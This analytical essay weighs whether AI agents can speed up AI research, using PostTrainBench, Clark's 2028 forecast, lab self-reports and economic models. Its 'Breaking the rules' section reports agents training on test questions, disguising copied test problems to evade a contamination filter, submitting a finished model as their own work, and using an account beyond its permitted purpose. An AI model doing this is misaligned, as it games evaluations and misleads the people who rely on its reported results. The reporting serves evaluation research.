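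Because harnesses can produce large gains, a low score may be a poor guide to what an agent could do with better instructions, and the milestone could arrive without a new model. But when the instructions contain what experienced people know about post-training, those people deserve part of the credit. That is why Cotra ruled out specialized harnesses in her game forecasts, though a company trying to speed up its own research would have no reason to exclude them.

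### Breaking the rules

Agents usually acknowledged the rule against training on the test, but some broke it. Rank and colleagues found 23 cases involving five agents in one set of newly evaluated agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Kimi K2.5 copied HumanEval questions into its training data and labelled them as synthetic examples. In another task, after several failed attempts at training Qwen3-1.7B, it submitted Alibaba's finished assistant instead and admitted this in the script.

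Some agents made more effort to hide what they had done. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems and added "_custom" to the function names but left the logic and tests unchanged. A filter that searched for the original names, like the one Opus 4.5 had written, would probably have missed the copies.

The judge flagged Opus 4.6 for contamination 12 times in 84 runs, more than any other agent. Eight of those cases involved HumanEval, which accounted for only 12 of the runs. If each case was a separate run, two-thirds of the HumanEval runs received the untrained model's score, which would help explain why Opus 4.6 did so poorly on that test. The penalty also means a later agent could get a higher score just by following the rules.

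PostTrainBench gives mixed evidence on whether more capable agents cheat more. The best agent also cheated the most, which Rank and colleagues see as a worrying link between ability and cheating. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no violations, while the much weaker MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 had several. There is better evidence that stronger agents can cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

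Whether an agent cheated is sometimes debatable. Opus 4.6 looked at which BFCL questions its model got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those mistakes. Kimi K2.5 studied HealthBench's grading criteria and wrote training data to match. Rank and colleagues count both as contamination. Human developers also study their models' mistakes, but they normally use a separate set of questions and save the real test for the end. The judge's instructions allow an agent to view the test questions as long as it doesn't train on them, so they don't clearly rule out this kind of behaviour.

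In another incident, GPT-5.1 Codex Max was allowed to use an OpenAI account only for grading creative writing. Early in the run, it noted that it couldn't use the account to generate training data, but several hours later, after repeated failures, it did. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

Contamination also casts some doubt on the benchmark's best-known result, in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's version. The public BFCL dataset has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and Rank and colleagues found that this agent repeatedly trained on it, with three of the four base models. The judge must have cleared the 89% run, since rejected runs receive the untrained model's score, but they acknowledge that the judge can miss violations. The agent averaged just 30.8%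 on BFCL, and its scores varied enormously between runs, as we would expect if the judge had rejected many of them.

The broader claim that agents can beat developers on this test has better support. An agent also reached 91% with SmolLM3, compared with the official score of 84%, even though Hugging Face had trained that model for tool use. GPT-5.6 Sol later got 93.5%. The other case in the original paper is weaker because an agent scored 33% with Gemma on GPQA against Google's 31%, and a two-point difference on 448 questions could easily be chance.

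### What passing the official score would show

Google needed a single Gemma that could chat, write code, use several languages and refuse dangerous requests. A PostTrainBench agent produces a separate model for each test, and nobody checks what else that model can still do. Passing 51.1% would therefore mean that 28 models, each trained for one test, had outscored four general-purpose models on those tests. A fairer comparison would require an agent to train one model for all seven tests, which would preferably also be scored on tests the agent had not been told about.

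The agents can also measure their models on the real test, so they can train ten versions and submit the one with the highest score. AIME has only 30 problems, so a model that solves 5% of them on average will often score four percentage points higher or lower by chance. If the chosen version was lucky, some of the extra points will disappear in the final evaluation. But a version that happens to suit those 30 problems will keep its advantage, even if it is no better at mathematics. Running the final evaluation on a hidden set of questions would remove that advantage.

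Agents can also draw on newer and stronger models than the official developers had. The official versions are fixed and date from 2025, while each new agent can search for the latest datasets and methods. Public training data often consists of answers written by a larger model. Agents sometimes write examples themselves, as Opus 4.5 did when it made up health questions and answers to train Gemma. The rules allow this, and it is a legitimate way to improve a small model, but it is less useful as evidence about frontier research, where no stronger model exists to supply the answers.

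The developers had far more computing power than the agents. Official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours, while an agent gets ten per task, or 280 for all 28 tasks. Rank and colleagues estimate that the GPUs cost at most about $30 per task. Usage fees for Opus 4.6 were $600 to $750, apparently for the whole set, which adds roughly $25 per task. A score above 51.1% would be remarkable even for specialists on that budget, because so little computing power limits both the amount of training and the number of ideas an agent can try.

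The weights also make it hard to pass by doing well only on the easy tests. If an agent's models matched the official ones everywhere except on AIME, where they stayed at Opus 4.6's 5%, the overall score would be 5.5 points too low. Perfect scores on BFCL and GSM8K would recover only 2.3 of those points. To pass, the agent's models would have to get much better at competition mathematics or do far better than the official ones on programming, science, writing or health.

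Health may be the easiest of these to exploit. The official models average 43.3% on HealthBench, leaving plenty of room to improve, and every ten extra points add 1.8 to the overall score. The version used here favours questions whose grading criteria reward complete answers, so an agent could train a model to write longer, more thorough replies, whether or not the advice was better. Opus 4.8 has already beaten the official SmolLM3 on this test. If an agent passes 51.1% overall, its scores on the individual tests will matter more than the total, because gains on AIME and HumanEval would be harder to explain by longer answers than gains on HealthBench.

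Passing 51.1% would therefore be better evidence of competent engineering than of faster research. Agents could eventually do it just by following published recipes with newer data, since the target is fixed. Most of their methods so far come from existing guides. The evidence for faster research would be stronger if an agent passed with a method that people then adopted for their own models.

The benchmark also lacks the human comparison that would be most informative about uplift. Nobody has given experienced engineers the same base models, one GPU and ten hours, and asked them to prepare for one test at a time. Like the agents, these engineers could specialize and use newer data, so they may be able to score well above the official score. If agents matched them, a company could hand over this kind of work and expect results of similar quality. Estimating the time saved would also require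 comparing engineers who work with an agent to engineers who work alone.

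## From research benchmarks to faster AI research

A high PostTrainBench score would show that an agent can do one research task. Forecasters care more about three larger claims: that AI does a substantial share of a laboratory's work, that it speeds up the laboratory's progress, and that it could replace the research staff. The earlier claims can be true without the later ones. Agents could write most of a laboratory's code but barely speed up its progress if everyone is waiting for a training run to finish. Researchers could also get twice as much done with AI while the laboratory still needed them to decide what was worth doing.

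### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *p* of the original time goes *s* times faster, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI makes half of a laboratory's research ten times faster, that half takes 5% of the original total time. The other half still takes 50%, so all the research together takes 55% of the original time, which makes it about 1.8 times faster.

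| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall, if that share goes 10 times faster | Overall, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The last few tasks matter a great deal, and they take up a growing share of people's time. In the first example, the slow half accounts for 91% of the remaining hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has already become the constraint at Anthropic because Claude produces code faster than people can review it.

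The formula assumes that the laboratory does the same work as before, which is often wrong. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have spent that much of an engineer's time on them, so counting all four years as time saved would overstate the speed-up. Extra work of this kind is worth something, but less than the hours it would have taken a person.

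### Clark's argument for 2028

In May 2026, Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, gave a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement. His argument has four steps:

1. Most progress in AI comes from engineering, and only occasionally from new ideas.
2. AI systems now do well on benchmarks that cover the main parts of that engineering.
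3. These trends will continue, and AI systems may also become creative enough to have research ideas.
4. So an AI system will probably be able to build its successor by the end of 2028.

Most of his evidence concerns single tasks, while his conclusion is about replacing everyone involved.

### Whether AI progress is mostly engineering

Clark describes the field as usually advancing in a loop, in which researchers take a system that works, give it more data and computing power, fix what breaks, and scale up again. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. Much ordinary research consists of rerunning an experiment with different settings, and a program can choose the settings too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the same case and uses the same Thomas Edison line about inspiration and perspiration, but Clark co-wrote it, so it isn't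 independent support.

The AI researcher Herbie Bradley disagrees about which work will remain for humans. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he expects models to take over junior researchers' work, but not research taste or the ability to put together a long-term agenda. Engineering might fill 99% of a laboratory's hours, yet whether it produces anything might depend on the research direction chosen in the other 1%. Amdahl's law accounts only for time, so it would understate the effect of choosing a bad direction.

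Clark replies that uncreative AI systems could still improve themselves, though more slowly. This is plausible under his definition, because a model could train a successor by following a known recipe with more computing power. But a successor built that way gives little reason to expect research to go faster than it does with people. Clark himself puts the chance for 2027 at only 30%, because he thinks research needs some creativity that AI systems haven't yet shown.

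The best evidence of creativity comes from mathematics. In May, Clark cited a project that used a Gemini model on around 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians found interesting. Progress has been fast since then. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* covers a November post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that after an upgrade one of the company's models began answering long-standing questions one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027. But people chose those mathematical problems, and checking a proof is usually easier than judging a research plan.

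### What the benchmarks test

For his second step, Clark relies largely on these results:

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training speed-up task | 2.9 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |

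CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper. The agent has to install the right software, run the code, and search the output for answers to questions about the results. One of the benchmark's creators declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5%. This ability is useful because getting somebody else's code to run can take a researcher a long time. But the agent doesn't have to judge whether the experiment was worth doing or whether the paper's conclusions follow from it.

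MLE-Bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. The agent works offline and submits an entry, which software scores by the competition's own measure. The headline score is the share of competitions in which the entry would have won at least a bronze medal against the original human competitors. The early result came from OpenAI's o1 and the later one from Gemini 3 with a harness that searches through possible solutions, so some of the improvement may be due to the harness. The models' training data may also include descriptions of the winning entries, since people have published many of them.

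In the training speed-up task, Anthropic gives a model code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and the model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In Anthropic's own tests of its models, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times with Claude Opus 4 to 16.5 with Opus 4.5, 30 with Opus 4.6 and 52 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach four times, but we can't tell from that how far a person could get in a week. The speed-up also depends on how slow the starting code was, so a 52-fold gain is unlikely on training code that specialists have already spent years improving.

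Clark also cites PostTrainBench, where the best agents had reached about half the official score, and an Anthropic AI safety experiment in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The experiment measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. If each researcher worked a 40-hour week, the agents had about ten times as many hours. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic sells.

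A program can score every one of these tests, which makes them easy to repeat but also unusually suitable for AI. An agent with a fixed target can try something, check its score and try again, and a developer can train a model by rewarding it for higher scores. Clark accepts this about writing the low-level code that runs a model on a chip, where it is easy to check whether a new version is faster. The same reasoning applies to most of his other examples.

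SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs in public software. In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the version that companies usually report, and The Decoder described the results in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

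The audit makes the very high scores look suspicious. It found faulty tests in at least 82 of 138 problems. Those 138 are 27.6% of the set, so the full set has 500. If the 93.9% refers to this version, the model failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 with faulty tests. It could have passed some of those by luck, but passing them would be much easier if it had seen the accepted fixes. Still, faulty tests and leaked problems can't explain most of the rise from 2%. Clark also offers evidence that doesn't come from benchmarks, which is that nearly everyone he meets at leading laboratories now codes entirely through AI systems.

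Clark says that every benchmark has flaws and that he cares about the trend across all of them. This is a good answer when the flaws differ, because the scores from a test with leaked questions and a test with a lenient grader are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. But all of these benchmarks are scored automatically. If AI systems are good at reaching fixed targets and poor at everything else, all the scores would still rise, so a fifth such test adds little to the first four. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark projections with real work and finds that the projected length of task AI can reliably complete is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

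### Whether the trends will continue

Scores on two of the four tests in the table are close to the maximum, so these tests can show little further improvement. The conclusion depends most on whether AI systems are getting better at research judgement, and there is much less data on that.

Anthropic researchers looked through real working sessions with Claude and found 129 moments where a person had gone in an unhelpful direction. They showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the person's choice. It judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

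The improvement between models is more informative than the comparison with people. Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so a model could beat the person in most of them and still have worse judgement overall. The test also covers only the next step in a project that someone has already started, and choosing a project may be a different skill.

Anthropic tells critics that research taste may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. It also admits that the curves could flatten, or that shortages of chips and electricity could hold progress back. Clark thinks that if no AI system can build its successor by the end of 2028, this will reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods. But a delay could have other causes, including a shortage of computing power or a decision to slow down. Help Net Security's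 *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI paused some of its training this year after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Clark doesn't calculate his 60% from the earlier steps. He says AI can already automate vast areas of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, so the remaining doubt is mostly about research judgement. His evidence is weakest there, so a reader could accept everything he reports about engineering and still reasonably choose a much lower number.

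### Giving agents an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research judgement more directly. The team includes Arvind Narayanan, who expects slow learning to delay AI's effects. They gave an agent only the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. Because the findings weren't online, the agent couldn't look them up or remember them from training. Each paper's authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

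One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was prepared for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, further credit for GPUs, and full web access. The instructions contained no hints about promising approaches.

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. They needed a person only for logistical matters such as a bug in the harness. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

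The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own, but the agents gave up on those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method would work. One of the original authors called that conclusion "a huge leap".

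The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers. In about fifteen rounds, their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it warned them about many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to design better experiments. If AI reviewers can recognize good research, research judgement would become another skill that developers could score automatically and train for. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one.

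The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have judged the papers harshly. They had also worked for months, while the agents had six days. But the short deadline doesn't explain much of the failure, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness failed in similar ways. Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have since released stronger models.

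These results fit Clark's claim that AI can do the engineering. Whether they count against his forecast depends on his first premise. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a score someone has already chosen.

### What the laboratories report

Only the laboratories can measure how much of their own work AI does, so the figures below are self-reported unless another source is named. Companies that sell AI agents have an interest in showing that agents are useful.

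Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

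Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the R&D Automation Index that Anthropic introduced in September. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, a person closely directs an AI that does large parts of the task. At AL4, the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating.

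A month earlier, the company had made a much more modest claim about its overall pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace.

Amdahl's law shows that these figures can all be true. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads goes ten times faster, another 64% goes one and a half times faster, and the last 10% doesn't change. The work as a whole then goes 1.8 times faster, if the index's shares correspond to shares of time. The fourfold estimate from staff is also compatible with this. If some work goes four times faster and the rest stays at the same speed, the overall pace doubles only when the faster work made up two-thirds of the total.

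OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September 2026, announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. The post defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a success rate or limit how much help the system can have. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* adds that over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

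OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in a second post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. So a month after OpenAI declared the intern milestone met, its agents still failed to finish most one-day tasks without help.

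Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers have learned what agents are good at, and understate it if they have started to delegate harder work.

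The company also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, pre-training researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that Codex had identified key insights. Post-training and safety monitoring researchers credited people with every idea for both models. These accounts rely on memory, and it is often hard to tell who first had an idea in a long conversation, but the change is in coming up with ideas, the part of research that benchmarks measure least.

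A Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), describes a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team or 30% of its computing power to keep the best agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team of 60 with agents would produce about as much as a team of 100 without them. By this rough estimate, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and the answers may reflect enthusiasm, but the estimate is roughly consistent with Anthropic's statement that its pace has not yet doubled.

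All these measures concern effort, tasks or opinions. OpenAI measures progress itself with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, but the two figures cover different periods. By contrast, the amount of work agents did per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. Some of that work will only affect later models, so the comparison may look different in a year.

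Faster progress would not have to come from AI. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI's models improved much faster at predicting text in 2026, which the company attributes mostly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only partly to automation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* points out that Anthropic hasn't separated AI's contribution from those of computing power, data and human research.

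### When faster research would feed on itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the feedback loop between better AI and faster research must be for progress to keep accelerating even if a laboratory stopped adding staff and computing power.

Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency. Training a model to match GPT-2, from 2019, now takes about 700 times less computing power than it did then. Progress accelerates by itself if

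$$a + b \times c > 1$$

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first, *a*, is how existing efficiency affects the rate of new improvements. It is below 1 when the easy discoveries come first, and well below 1 in most industries. The second, *b*, is how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises, and *c* is how much faster improvements arrive when AI is more capable.

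In an invented example where *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the total is 0.8, and growth slows unless the laboratory keeps adding people or computing power. If AI became twice as useful for research, *c* would be 1, the total would be 1.2, and growth would speed up.

Replacing all the researchers would therefore not guarantee an explosion of progress. Even fully automated research can slow down if the difficulty of making discoveries rises fast enough. Agents that do everything except choose good experiments will be limited by the number of people who can choose them. Agents that do everything will still have to wait for experiments to run, and good data may become scarce. In the model, each of these shortages reduces how much a better AI adds to research, so the loop can weaken over time.

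Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate how close the loop is to sustaining its own acceleration. They calculate that it would do so if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They think it has been rising and don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon.

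The 9% figure depends heavily on how far we trust those reports. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came out in February 2025. At 14 points a year, the index would have risen about 15 points by March 2026, when Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain. That works out to between 9% and 10% per point. By August 2026, the index would have risen about 21 points. If Anthropic's research was then less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI, the gain was under 3.5% per point. Both estimates assume that AI gave little help before February 2025, and the company's overall pace isn't quite the same as the productivity in the model. Even so, a gain under 3.5% would put the loop much further from the threshold.

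The loop could also become strong without having much effect outside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow abilities, such as making training code run faster, and the broad abilities that most jobs require. An AI with excellent narrow abilities could keep making AI training more efficient while its broad abilities improve only slowly. PostTrainBench and the training speed-up task both measure narrow abilities, so scores on them could rise rapidly even if this happens.

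To narrow the uncertainty, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing power, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI has made an early attempt to measure that share through interviews about who had the ideas for its models, but a count of ideas that people remember is much less useful than a record of which changes improved a model and who proposed them.

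## Whether automated research needs human-like learning

An AI that learned as quickly as a person could probably learn to do research. Forecasters disagree about whether AI has to learn that quickly before it can automate research. If it does, forecasters should watch AI's performance in games more closely, because the necessary ability would appear there first. If it doesn't, companies could automate much of their research with AI that learns slowly, and a forecaster waiting for a game milestone would notice too late.

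### Patel's argument from what laboratories buy

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks slow learning is the main thing holding AI back. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his own production tasks, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. He rated the results 5 out of 10. His main complaint was that the tools, unlike a human editor, never got better with experience.

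In December he looked at how the laboratories spend their money. His argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) runs roughly like this:

1. Laboratories train skills into their models separately. A whole industry sells them practice environments that teach a model to navigate a web browser, say, or build a financial model in Excel.
2. A model that could learn on the job would pick up these skills by itself. If such a model were about to arrive, the spending would be pointless.
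3. The laboratories keep spending, so they must expect their models to go on learning poorly.
4. Most jobs depend on skills particular to one company, or even one day, and nobody can train all of those in beforehand.
5. AI that can do most jobs is therefore not close.

Patel illustrates the fourth step with a dinner conversation. A biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. But another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and its staff have a hundred other small tasks. Each task would need its own training run, whereas a human assistant learns them all from a few corrections.

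He still expects enormous effects once AI can learn this way, because billions of copies could then pool what each had learned at work. He guessed that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, and that it would come through gradual improvements that competitors would soon copy.

The third step is the weakest. A company that expected to have a model that learns quickly in three years would still teach its current models Excel, because customers already pay for that skill. Training a common skill once also costs less than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but not for skills that only one company needs. The spending is at most evidence of what executives believe, and they may be wrong.

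Patel also considers the reply that laboratories only need to build an automated researcher, which can then work out how to make AI learn efficiently. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. But inventors don't need the ability they are trying to build, as IBM's engineers could not play chess at Deep Blue's level. Those engineers were still capable learners, so the example doesn't show that a slow learner could invent efficient learning.

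### The AlphaStar objection

A stronger sceptical view is that no realistic amount of data or computing power can make up for slow learning. Its usual example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 games between people, then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years before it reached the game's top league. Even someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, and AlphaStar's self-play was more than 2,500 times as long.

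DeepMind could do this because a computer can simulate StarCraft, but nobody can simulate 60,000 years of psychotherapy, and most real sessions aren't recorded, for privacy reasons. Jobs also change. Some players suspected that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because its opponents had played it often enough to learn its habits, while AlphaStar had stopped learning. On this view, research is a particularly bad job for a system that learns slowly, since every new result changes what is worth trying next.

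However, AlphaStar learned only by changing its weights. A language model can also learn in context, and GPT-6 Astra finished unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people while its weights stayed fixed. The 2,500-fold gap therefore applies to learning through weight changes, and it may greatly overstate current systems' disadvantage on short tasks. The objection is stronger for work that lasts months, because a model then has to remember and use far more than it can learn in one game.

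Running many copies of an AI system at once can also make up for slow learning. In a reply to the December essay, a reader imagines a company's AI systems deciding which skill they lack, then collecting data and building training environments for it. If they needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person but 10,000 copies were gathering it at once, they would learn the skill in a tenth of the time. The reader admits that this wouldn't work for learning to win a war, because 1,000 copies can't be put into 1,000 different wars. AI research falls somewhere in between, because a laboratory can run thousands of small experiments at once but only a few of its largest training runs.

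### How slow learners could advance research

If most AI progress comes from engineering, as Clark believes, an AI that learns slowly but knows the standard techniques could contribute a great deal to AI research. METR (2026) tested a version of this idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43. METR's researcher, with help from Claude Code, then rated how original each change was.

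Changes that needed little or moderate originality made training about 21 times faster, and the more original ideas multiplied that speedup by only about 1.5. One record saved a lot of time by switching to a newly released software library, which took hardly any invention from the contributor, though someone had to invent the library first. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an original idea, compared with a third of the later ones, so contributors may have been running out of good ideas to borrow. The early exception was Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights, which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

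Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. None of the four was especially original, but recent human records seemed no more original. One agent, Station, discovered that the training code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR warned in July that reports of AI contributions like these favour successes, which makes it hard to generalize from them.

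The engineering case has become stronger since then. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tested agents on six model-building tasks against human baselines, and at least one agent beat the baseline on five of them without needing to learn as quickly as people. In pre-training, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a perplexity of 12.77, compared with 14.17 for the recipe behind OLMo 2, an open model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. No agent beat the human baseline in post-training, although three came close.

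In-context learning might also replace learning on the job. The reader who replied to Patel suggests that practice in enough different environments could teach a model to work out new situations in general, just as pre-training on enough text taught models common sense. The model would keep notes and improve as it worked. If so, Patel's second step fails, because the spending he calls pointless could produce a model that learns quickly.

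Results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this idea, but results on longer tasks support it less. In July, leading models still showed no improvement across 30 playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of agents working on research tasks and found a possible reason. In 310 speedrun experiments, only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements beat the run's previous best, yet the agents built on 91% of these supposed improvements in later experiments. On Chip-Bench, a hardware-design benchmark, the figures were 29% and 52%.

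An agent that records a false discovery in its notes will learn the wrong lesson, and a longer memory may only preserve the mistake. But such errors might be easy to reduce. Only 1% of the speedrun experiments that agents judged unhelpful were real improvements, so most of the errors came from accepting apparent improvements too readily. Repeating a promising experiment before building on it would catch many of these errors, though it would take more computing time.

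Finally, automated researchers might discover how to make AI learn from less data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) relies on a distinction like Chollet's, between a trained program and the process that produced it. AlphaZero's learning method, for example, produced programs that mastered chess and Go. A learning method that automated researchers developed on digital tasks could therefore work for many real jobs, even if the researchers could not do those jobs themselves.

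Forethought agrees that the first AI systems to match human researchers will probably still learn slowly. They will know today's techniques from millions of articles and code examples, but may struggle with their own inventions, which nobody has written about yet. Forethought calls this difficulty a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress but not stop it. It would be surprised if the data problems it examines made a research-driven acceleration take more than twice as long.

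This part of the argument assumes that AI can already match a company's human researchers. Forethought is less confident that AI will get that far, and accepts that a shortage of data showing good research judgement could cause a significant delay. The argument therefore addresses the claim that AIs that learn slowly could never speed up AI progress by themselves, but much of Patel's doubt is about whether they would become good enough researchers.

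### Contests with limited training data

A few contests test both claims together, because the research problem is to make a model learn more from less data. If an AI agent wins one, it has done useful research and produced a more efficient learner.

BabyLM is an annual contest to train language models on small amounts of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits the smallest track to 10 million words. A model can train on them more than once, up to 100 million words in total. The score averages nine measures, including grammar, keeping track of objects that move, and how closely the model's predictions match human reading times.

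*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), by Yang, Zhu and colleagues, reports that the AI research system they developed, Qiushi Engine, had the highest score on this track's public leaderboard in September. It scored 42.25, and the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. The developers set the goals and the requirements for each stage, and the system designed and ran the experiments. One of its ideas was to pair passages with shorter restatements of the same content. Shortening the restatements freed enough words to add 2,061 pairs, an increase of about 20%, without exceeding the word limit.

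The lead is small, and about two-thirds of it comes from the two measures of how closely a model resembles human readers and learners. Another team's model had a higher average on the other seven measures. Qiushi Engine also chose one of its first model's settings by checking which scored best on the evaluation, so some of that model's score may be luck. Yang and colleagues found that Qiushi Engine's final training method added only about 0.13 points compared with training the same model for longer. The result is still evidence that an AI system can do competitive research on data efficiency, though the developers wrote the report themselves.

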